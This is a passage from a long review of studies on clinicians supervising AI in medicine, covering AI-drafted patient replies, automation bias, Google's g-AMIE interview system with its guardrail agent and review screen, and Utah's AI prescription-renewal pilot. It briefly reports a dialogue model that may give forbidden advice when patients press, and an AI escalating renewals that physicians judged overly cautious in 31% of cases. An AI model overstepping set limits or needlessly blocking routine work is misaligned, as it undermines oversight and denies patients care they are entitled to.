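| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 |

The transcriptionists' editing removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the physicians' review removed about half of the rest. The physicians may have had the harder task, since the obvious mistakes were already gone. But 16 of the signed notes still contained the blanks and question marks that transcriptionists leave for the physician to fill in when they cannot make out a word, which suggests hasty reading. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

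These results are a poor guide to reviewing AI drafts today. A clinician using an AI scribe normally has no transcriptionist to edit the note first. Speech recognition errors were also often obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial" in the name of an examination, whereas a language model's errors usually fit the sentence around them.

### Why omissions are harder to see

In the dictation study, one physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to be taken every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician noticed, so the signed note contained a normal-looking order to take the opioid every four hours. Missing words made up 34.7% of errors in the software's output and 40.5% of those in the signed notes, which suggests that reviewers were somewhat better at removing other kinds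 of error.

When a draft omits something important, the reviewer has no false statement to look up. In Biro's experiment, the reply about the child with ketoacidosis contained generic information about stomach viruses. A physician could have agreed with every sentence, but the reply didn't tell the family to get urgent care. To notice the omission, the physician had to work out from the parent's message what the reply should contain, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

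The experiment is weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch. Five physicians corrected the ketoacidosis draft and at most seven corrected any other, a difference that could easily be chance. Fabrications can also be more dangerous than omissions. In research that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, scribes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript and fabricated 1.47% of the sentences in the note, but 44% of the fabrications could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

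AI-drafted replies to patient messages often leave out questions that the clinician should ask. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft said that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. In the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, 36% of the clinicians' replies to the test messages asked about symptoms and 30% asked about medication. With minimal instructions, only 2% of the smaller models' drafts asked about symptoms and 5% about medication. These shares rose to 26% and 13% when the instructions described the kinds of content a reply might need.

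The comparison is a little unfair to the AI because many of the clinicians' replies came from paid experts who had ample time and a form with a separate box for each kind of content. Of the replies clinicians had sent to patients during normal work, only 5% asked about symptoms and 2% about medication. Busy clinicians leave out these questions too, so a reviewer in a hurry may not notice that a draft lacks them.

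Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking a draft against the source record instead of judging whether it sounds plausible. Clinicians answering messages could also read what the patient wrote and decide what the reply must contain before looking at the draft. None of these studies tested whether this would raise the detection rate, but it would keep the draft from shaping their first impression of the case.

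### Which messages need a full read

A full read means reading the patient's whole message, the relevant part of the record and every line of the draft. Three kinds of message need it most:

- **New symptoms.** The right reply may be a question or an examination instead of advice, as with the woman who might have been pregnant. The clinician has to consider causes that the draft does not mention.
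- **Medication changes.** A wrong name, dose or frequency can be a matter of one word, as in the oxycodone order. The clinician should compare each of these with the current medication list, along with the patient's allergies and other drugs.
- **Urgent signs.** Chest pain, trouble breathing, a swollen leg or a child with diabetes who is vomiting may need care within hours. The clinician has to check that the reply tells the patient where to go and how soon, and a phone call may be safer than a message the patient might not open until the next day.

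Messages about appointments, forms and clinic policies usually need only a quick check of the facts. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most editing time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. If a hospital gave the model its current booking rules, or had office staff answer these messages, physicians would have more time for the clinical ones. General health advice needs more checking than scheduling messages but less than clinical interpretation. Spotting the outdated vaccination guidance in Biro's example would not have required a search through the patient's record, but somebody had to know that the recommendations had changed.

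A hospital should sort messages by what the patient wrote rather than by how the draft looks, because the ketoacidosis draft looked like a routine reply about a stomach bug. Some messages belong to more than one group. A patient may ask for a repeat prescription and mention in the last line that her leg has been swollen since a long flight. That message needs a full read even though most of it is routine.

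## Physicians deciding whether to trust an AI answer

Physicians also ask AI for advice on a diagnosis or a treatment. A physician can work out her own answer and compare it with the AI's, whereas a clinician who starts from a drafted message usually doesn't. If the answers differ, she has to decide which one to trust, and she may reject a correct AI answer or give up her own correct answer for a wrong one.

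### An experiment with 46 physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both mistakes. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each of them 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They marked each passage as supporting or not supporting the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. The study invitation did not mention that some of the AI's answers were wrong.

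Across the 736 pairs of responses, accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the AI. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures that cover only the cases in which the AI's advice could make a difference:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a physician who was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. It was 64.3% (110 of 171).
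- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a physician who was right resisted the AI's wrong answer. It was 64.6% (31 of 48).

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so these physicians were not simply deferring to it. But the results differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer.

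| Measure | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Relative self-reliance | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the cited passage may deal with the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and that the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

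Physicians still had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the cited passage supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time when most did not. Apparent support is therefore a good clue on average, but it misleads physicians in the small number of cases where the AI is wrong and the passage seems to support it. Hospitals most need physicians to object in those cases.

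The experiment does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to give in. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer. Physicians who already believed the answer may have been more inclined to think the passages supported it. The 35% figure also comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. But even 53% is far below the 92% for unsupported answers, so the difference is probably real.

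### How accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors

The effect of advice on the number of right answers is

W × A − R × (1 − S)

Here W is the number of cases where the physician is wrong and the AI is right, and R is the number where the physician is right and the AI is wrong. A is relative AI reliance, and S is relative self-reliance.

Suppose that physicians answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right on their own. An AI tool gives the right answer to 200 of the questions they got wrong (W = 200) and a wrong answer to 50 of the questions they got right (R = 50). A hospital tries two versions of the tool. The first shows only an answer, and physicians are suspicious of it. They switch to the AI's answer in 35% of the cases where it would correct them (A = 35%) and keep their own in 90% of the cases where it would mislead them (S = 90%). They correct 70 answers and spoil 5, ending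 with 765 right. The second version adds citations that look convincing, and A rises to 75% while S falls to 40%. Physicians now correct 150 answers and spoil 30, ending with 820 right.

Accuracy is higher with citations, at 82% instead of 76.5%. But physicians who had the right answer resist only 20 of the 50 wrong suggestions, compared with 45 without citations. The hospital might accept this, since a wrong answer harms the patient whether it came from the physician or the AI. The tradeoff becomes much worse if the AI is less reliable. Suppose the hospital uses the same tool for a group of patients where W is 100 and R is 150. Physicians would still gain 20 right answers without citations, but with citations they would lose 15 and do worse than with no AI.

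Such conditions are realistic. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had rated its evidence sufficient, fewer than half of their original set. Physicians in a clinic will also ask questions for which the evidence is insufficient. A hospital that tracks only average accuracy would not notice that its physicians had become worse at resisting wrong advice until the advice became less accurate.

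### Automation bias and experience

Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests, since in another experiment the paper cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

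In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether expertise protects against automation bias. They had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assign every image a category on BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale that helps decide what care a patient needs next. Before choosing a category, the radiologists saw one that supposedly came from an AI. These suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

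| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that this group had worked for more than 15 years on average.

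This is earlier work with simulated advice, and its figures probably overstate the problem in clinics. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and began with ten correct ones to make the system seem credible. As Sánchez points out, the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The table also compares readings made with wrong suggestions to those made with correct ones, not to unaided readings, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions improving the readings.

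A smaller study found that experience gave stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI's finding was a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both times, though with only 30 readings per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The task may also matter. An expert can look at the vessel the AI has marked and see that it is normal, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement on a scale, which leaves more room for a suggestion to sway her.

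In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but the rate of automation bias was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range of older studies from other medical fields. Under time pressure, the bias was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

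The two studies counted different things, so the 7% does not show that pathologists are much harder to mislead than radiologists. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which wrong advice overturned an expert's correct estimate. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including some mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. The pathologists had also already judged the same images on their own, and the researchers had not tried to win their trust with a run of correct advice.

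Rates of this kind also depend heavily on the denominator. In the dermatology experiment, physicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times. That is 35% of the 48 cases in which it could have happened, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. The 35% figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how its reviewers will react to a wrong suggestion. To estimate how many patients this will affect, the hospital also needs to know how often the AI is wrong.

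### Physicians with AI compared with AI alone

Randomised trials have not found that physicians working with an AI do better than the AI alone, as they would if they caught its mistakes and accepted its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, along with their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual resources. Experts who did not know which group had written an answer scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

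Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model, whereas the researchers had carefully developed the instructions for the AI-only test. Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed this up in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the same cases and scoring method. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy physicians took part. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only ordinary resources. The AI alone averaged 87%.

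The design of the tool therefore seems to matter, although the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with generative AI. But physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone in either trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports another trial, in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment and care decisions by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Those physicians did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone either, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*.

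The dermatology experiment helps to explain why. Its published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so physicians would have done better by accepting every AI answer than by using their own judgement, which got 82.6% right. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases the AI got wrong, a detection rate of 34%, close to the one third that Biro and colleagues found for drafted messages. But they also got 67 cases wrong that the AI had got right. In 61 of these they kept their own wrong answer, and in six they dropped a right answer even though the AI agreed with it.

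Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in the medical journal JAMA that physician supervision of AI may sometimes lower accuracy, according to a summary in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together improved results when people were better than the model, and worsened them when the model was better. One of the article's four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in it.

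Their argument is strong for written test cases but weaker for clinics. In the trials by Goh and by Everett, somebody other than the AI had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. A physician who has met the patient may know that the summary is wrong, but physicians in these trials could not use such knowledge. The scores also do not measure harm. If the 31 errors the dermatologists caught had been dangerous and the 67 they introduced minor, their review would have been worthwhile despite the lower score.

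The results undermine the assumption that adding a physician always makes an AI system safer. A hospital has to count the correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones as well as the errors they catch. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more chances to introduce them. Review is then most likely to help when physicians have information that the AI lacks, or when they overrule it only for a specific reason, such as an allergy missing from the summary.

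### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

As with drafted messages, physicians could record their own answers before they see the AI's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first opinion a person sees pulls their own towards it. The hospital could also use these records to see when physicians changed their minds and whether they were right to.

There is little evidence that answering before seeing the AI's opinion protects physicians against wrong advice. The physicians in the dermatology experiment all answered first, yet they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so following it more closely would raise the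 average, and this result therefore does not refute the proposal. Neither study compared how well physicians resisted wrong advice when they answered before and after seeing the AI's opinion.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can anchor on the physician's answer. When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The AI was instructed to disregard the physician's view and produce its own list. But in a sample of 58 cases, that list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. A physician may then mistake her own opinion for independent confirmation. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's answer before the AI sees the physician's, and by showing it to her only after she has committed to her own.

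Answering first also takes time, which is easiest to justify for a difficult diagnosis, where the physician has to think the case through anyway.

### Checking the cited source

Developers often add citations so that users can verify an answer. The dermatology experiment tested this under favourable conditions, because the software highlighted the relevant sentences and the physicians had to judge every passage before they could continue. When they found no support for a wrong answer, they resisted it in 23 of 25 cases, but the check failed when a passage seemed to support the answer.

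One reason may be that the physicians were asked whether the text contained enough information to support the AI's answer, which directs attention to evidence in its favour. A physician could instead ask whether the passage rules out her own answer. If it fits both answers equally well, it gives her no reason to switch. She could also look for a source that the AI did not select, which the study's rules did not allow. Chanda and colleagues propose, but did not test, having software warn users when its search found only weak evidence and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

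AI explanations are not a substitute for checking the answer. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. They also cite research in which explanations written by a language model contained errors but still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

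### Planting known errors

A hospital can plant errors in AI answers to measure what share its reviewers catch. Telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed might also help them catch more, because they may check more carefully if they expect errors.

So far, researchers have planted errors mostly to test reviewers rather than to make them more alert. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers put clinically significant errors into some of the suggestions one group received, and that group's reasoning scores were significantly lower. The course did not fully protect the physicians from these errors, but it may still have helped; as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

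The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues kept trusting wrong labels even though they saw every result, which gives some reason to doubt that feedback alone would be enough. In a second experiment, the physicians also failed to realise that the drug did not work at all. But that feedback was hard to interpret, because patients could recover without the drug, so one recovery was weak evidence of whether a label was right. A message that reads "this dose was ten times too high and you approved it" is much less ambiguous.

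After missing three planted errors, a physician may start to reject good advice, which the dermatology experiment suggests is already the more common mistake. The hospital should therefore also include answers it knows are right and track how often reviewers wrongly change them. It would also have to keep planted errors from reaching patients. For example, when a physician approved an order based on a planted error, the software could immediately block the order and show the correction.

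## A review screen for physicians who oversee an AI that interviews patients

Most of the physicians in the studies above received AI text or advice and had to work out for themselves how to check it. Google researchers designed the AI and the physician's review together in g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes the system, which interviews a patient by text chat but is not allowed to tell the patient what is wrong or what to do. It then writes a note and a draft message. A physician later reviews both and decides what to tell the patient.

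### Where the limit lies

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. Recommendations include drugs, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. g-AMIE may ask any question, but it must leave all such advice to the physician.

No physician has to attend the interview with g-AMIE. By contrast, Mo, a chat service from the health company Alan, needs doctors on duty whenever patients are chatting, because a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. With g-AMIE, ten patients could describe their symptoms at midnight and one physician could go through the ten notes in the morning. The physician still reviews the advice before it is released, but not every sentence of the conversation.

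The limit could be dangerous in an emergency. On a literal reading, telling a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance is a recommendation tailored to that patient, so g-AMIE would have to leave it to a physician who may not open the case for hours. A clinic would need a way to escalate urgent cases during the interview, like the alert that Grow Therapy's coach sends to the treating therapist.

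### The interview and the note

g-AMIE consists of three agents, which are copies of one language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) with different instructions.

The dialogue agent begins the interview by taking a general history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what it has understood, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

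The guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. The dialogue agent already has instructions not to give advice, but a model trained to be helpful may still do so when worried patients press for answers. Even people find it hard to judge what counts as advice. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement was only 80%. The guardrail model matched the final labels 96% of the time, but those labels came from the two students who agreed most with each other, which may make the task look easier than it is.

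The third agent writes the note in the SOAP format, which physicians already use:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports, including symptoms, past illnesses, drugs and allergies.
- **Objective:** measurements and test results, which in a text chat are limited to what the patient can supply, such as a temperature.
- **Assessment:** the possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with reasons.
- **Plan:** tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.

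The agent writes the first two sections from the transcript, bases the other two on them, and writes the message to the patient last. This order lets the reviewer check the first half of the note against the transcript and the second half against her medical knowledge. The agent must also write "N/A" wherever the interview yielded no information, so that the reviewer can see when, for example, an allergy history is missing. This is one of the few practical defences against omissions.

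### What ten physicians asked for

Before building the review screen, the researchers held one-hour video calls with ten outpatient physicians with six to more than 30 years of experience. They first asked how the physicians take over a patient from a colleague. Then they told them to think of the AI as a junior doctor checking in by text, and gave them 20 minutes to sketch the screen they would want.

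All ten wanted the SOAP format because they had trained with it and could grasp a case quickly from it. They also wanted to be able to edit every part of the note and to read the full conversation, so they could see how the AI had reached its conclusions. The finished screen, which Google calls the "clinician cockpit", has the transcript on the left, the editable note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Below the message, the physician can either send it, with or without edits, or ask for a follow-up consultation if the interview didn't provide enough information.

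The two choices were too few. In later interviews, seven physicians who had used the screen asked for ways to call the patient, order a blood test or scan, or send an ambulance. They also wanted the screen to state where the patient was, such as an emergency department or a primary care clinic, because the right plan depends on the setting.

The screen also shows the AI's diagnosis beside the transcript from the start, so it does nothing to keep the physician from anchoring on that diagnosis. The study did not test a version that hides the diagnosis until the physician has entered her own.

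### The experiment

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 invented cases. Patient actors played each case three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants work under a physician's supervision in many places. The 20 physicians, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants had to withhold advice, as g-AMIE did, and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

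Twenty other physicians then acted as overseers. Each had at least five years' experience (the median was 12) and had supervised colleagues before. Nobody told them who had conducted each interview, but some may have guessed because g-AMIE's notes were so much longer. Finally, 19 other physicians graded the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
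|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept within the limit on advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall result graded poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

No grader thought that g-AMIE had definitely given advice. But only one grader judged each interview on this point, and the students' disagreements suggest that another might have judged some differently. The diagnosis figures come from a model grader based on the same Gemini model as g-AMIE. It could have given higher scores to answers in its own style, though the physicians who graded the diagnoses also ranked g-AMIE first.

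The table is a poor guide to whether g-AMIE interviews patients better than clinicians do. Stutz and Harris, two of the researchers, warn in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025) that the experiment probably underestimates clinicians considerably. None of the clinicians had trained for this way of working. Physicians in particular learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis as they go, and they normally tell the patient what they think. The clinicians also had to work by text, without examining anyone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

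### What the overseers changed

The overseers edited heavily, and judged that 40% of the sections across the three groups needed a change likely to matter clinically. In g-AMIE's notes, they changed the plan more than any other section, and judged that half of the plans needed such a change. They added tests or more urgent care, removed fabrications, and cut text more often than they did from the clinicians' notes. A typical cut was the AI's reasons for its list of diagnoses.

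According to the graders, these edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. Edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 12 cases, and edits to the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' notes improved them in ten. In g-AMIE's plans, the overseers' edits tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up advice better.

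Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this is regression towards the mean, because a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better. The grading may also penalise harmless edits. An overseer who cuts the reasons for a diagnosis saves the next reader time, but a grader may find the shorter assessment less convincing. Some overseers also edited with billing or other clinicians in mind, which the graders did not assess.

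A further reason may be that the overseers had almost no information that g-AMIE lacked. They could not see the patient or open a medical record, and they read the same transcript as the AI. The result therefore fits the JAMA argument that epocrates summarised, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who know the patient.

### What they missed

The graders considered the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3%, they thought the message needed different edits from those the overseer had made, and in the remaining 6.7%, they thought the interview had not produced enough information. They were more critical of decisions in the other two groups.

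g-AMIE fabricated information about as often as the clinicians misremembered it, and the overseers consistently corrected the fabrications, which was probably easier with the transcript next to the note. Omissions were a larger problem. The graders found that plans from all three groups often lacked a follow-up, and that several failed to call for more urgent care when the patient needed it, while few called for it needlessly. Even in the paper's example of the screen, the note does not mention that the patient might have to go into hospital. According to the model grader, g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the next steps that the case writers had listed, slightly more than the clinicians' plans did.

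Some omissions happen during the interview, before the note is written. The case writers listed ten warning signs to ask about in each case, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, more than either group of clinicians. A good clinician would not ask about all ten. But if the AI never asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, the transcript contains no answer. The overseer has to notice the missing question in a long and otherwise thorough interview, and her only remedy on this screen is a follow-up consultation. The overseers declined to send g-AMIE's message in four of the 60 cases.

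### How much time it saves

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, so differences between the two studies may explain some of the gap.

Even at face value, the time saved is less than one physician overseeing many interviews would suggest. If a text consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12, so a physician can handle five patients an hour instead of three. The larger gain is in scheduling, since patients can start without waiting for a free physician, and she can review when it suits her.

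Shorter notes might save more time. Overseers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because there was more to read, and in later interviews they described editing as mentally demanding. They asked for bullet points instead of g-AMIE's long paragraph on the patient's history. The experiment also didn't test long shifts. The 20 overseers had 180 cases between them, or about nine each, and a physician with 40 notes in her queue may be more prone to automation bias.

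### AMIE with real patients

Google has since tried AMIE in a clinic, but with a different form of oversight. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Because this version told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, a physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and could stop it.

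The supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. They added something on three occasions, to correct a date that AMIE had got wrong, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of chats that supervisors corrected or added to at up to six. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

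It is encouraging that none of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints, and anyone clinic staff had already judged to need emergency care.

The trial shows how later review can fail in a busy clinic, though it did not test g-AMIE's arrangement, in which a physician reviews the case later and the patient hears nothing until then. The physicians seeing the patients received the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had not had a chance to read either. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE had no connection to the clinic's records. Some physicians also found it inefficient to receive them outside their usual preparation time, since they then had to review the same patient more than once.

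The consequences of a skipped review depend on what the AI may tell patients before a physician reviews the case. In Boston, patients heard the possible diagnoses whether or not their physician read the transcript. With g-AMIE, a patient whose case nobody opens gets no advice. The wait may also be harmful, but the clinic can see the unopened case in the queue and set a deadline for it.

The Boston results also suggest that physicians can make treatment plans more practical and cost-effective when they have more information than the transcript. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final one in 90% of the 98 cases that Brodeur and colleagues analysed, and graders found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between its treatment plans and the physicians'. But the graders rated the physicians' plans higher on practicality and cost-effectiveness. Unlike AMIE, the physicians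 could examine the patient and read the medical record.

Google has announced a larger, randomised trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare the AI with standard practice for patients across the country (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. The announcement does not specify whether physicians will watch the conversations live, as in Boston, or review them afterwards.

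## Utah's AI prescription renewals: from checking every case to checking a sample

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI system renew patients' prescriptions. The system comes from Doctronic, an American company that offers a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians. At first a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If that goes well, physicians will check the renewals afterwards, and eventually they will check only a sample. Garfield.Law, an English law firm that works through AI, plans to reduce its checks in a similar way.

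Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the profession's regulator agrees. Its terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title. Federal law still applies. It technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

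### How the system renews a prescription

A patient who is running out of blood pressure tablets creates an account, proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can send it to a physician.

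The AI may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and may not change the dose. Its list of about 190 drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office has since also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

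### The three phases of review

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts differ on two of these points. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that physicians would review the first 250 cases in each drug class. The agreement sets a single total of 250 patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot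 program in Utah* reports that the company checks 10% of cases in phase 2, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

The new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. A group could therefore reach 250 prescriptions with far fewer than 250 patients.

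In Phase 2, physicians still review every case, but only after the AI has issued the renewal, so they can no longer stop a wrong one from reaching the pharmacy. If a physician finds an error a week later, the patient may already have taken seven doses. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, although state officials later wrote that they must happen "soon after" the AI issues the prescription.

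The signed agreement also sets no pass mark for what Doctronic must measure in phase 1, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often the pharmacy receives the prescription. This leaves the decision to the office's judgement and makes Doctronic's method of calculating the figures important.

Seven months after the January 2026 launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, with one extension of up to a year allowed. The office's FAQ describes continuing the pilot as a separate decision but doesn't report that decision, so it is unclear whether the pilot was still running in December 2026.

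### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

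For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals and escalated 280. The first physician agreed with about 655 of the renewals and 193 of the escalations, or about 85% of the decisions. Most of the disagreement was over escalations she considered unnecessary, which take time but are less dangerous than wrong approvals.

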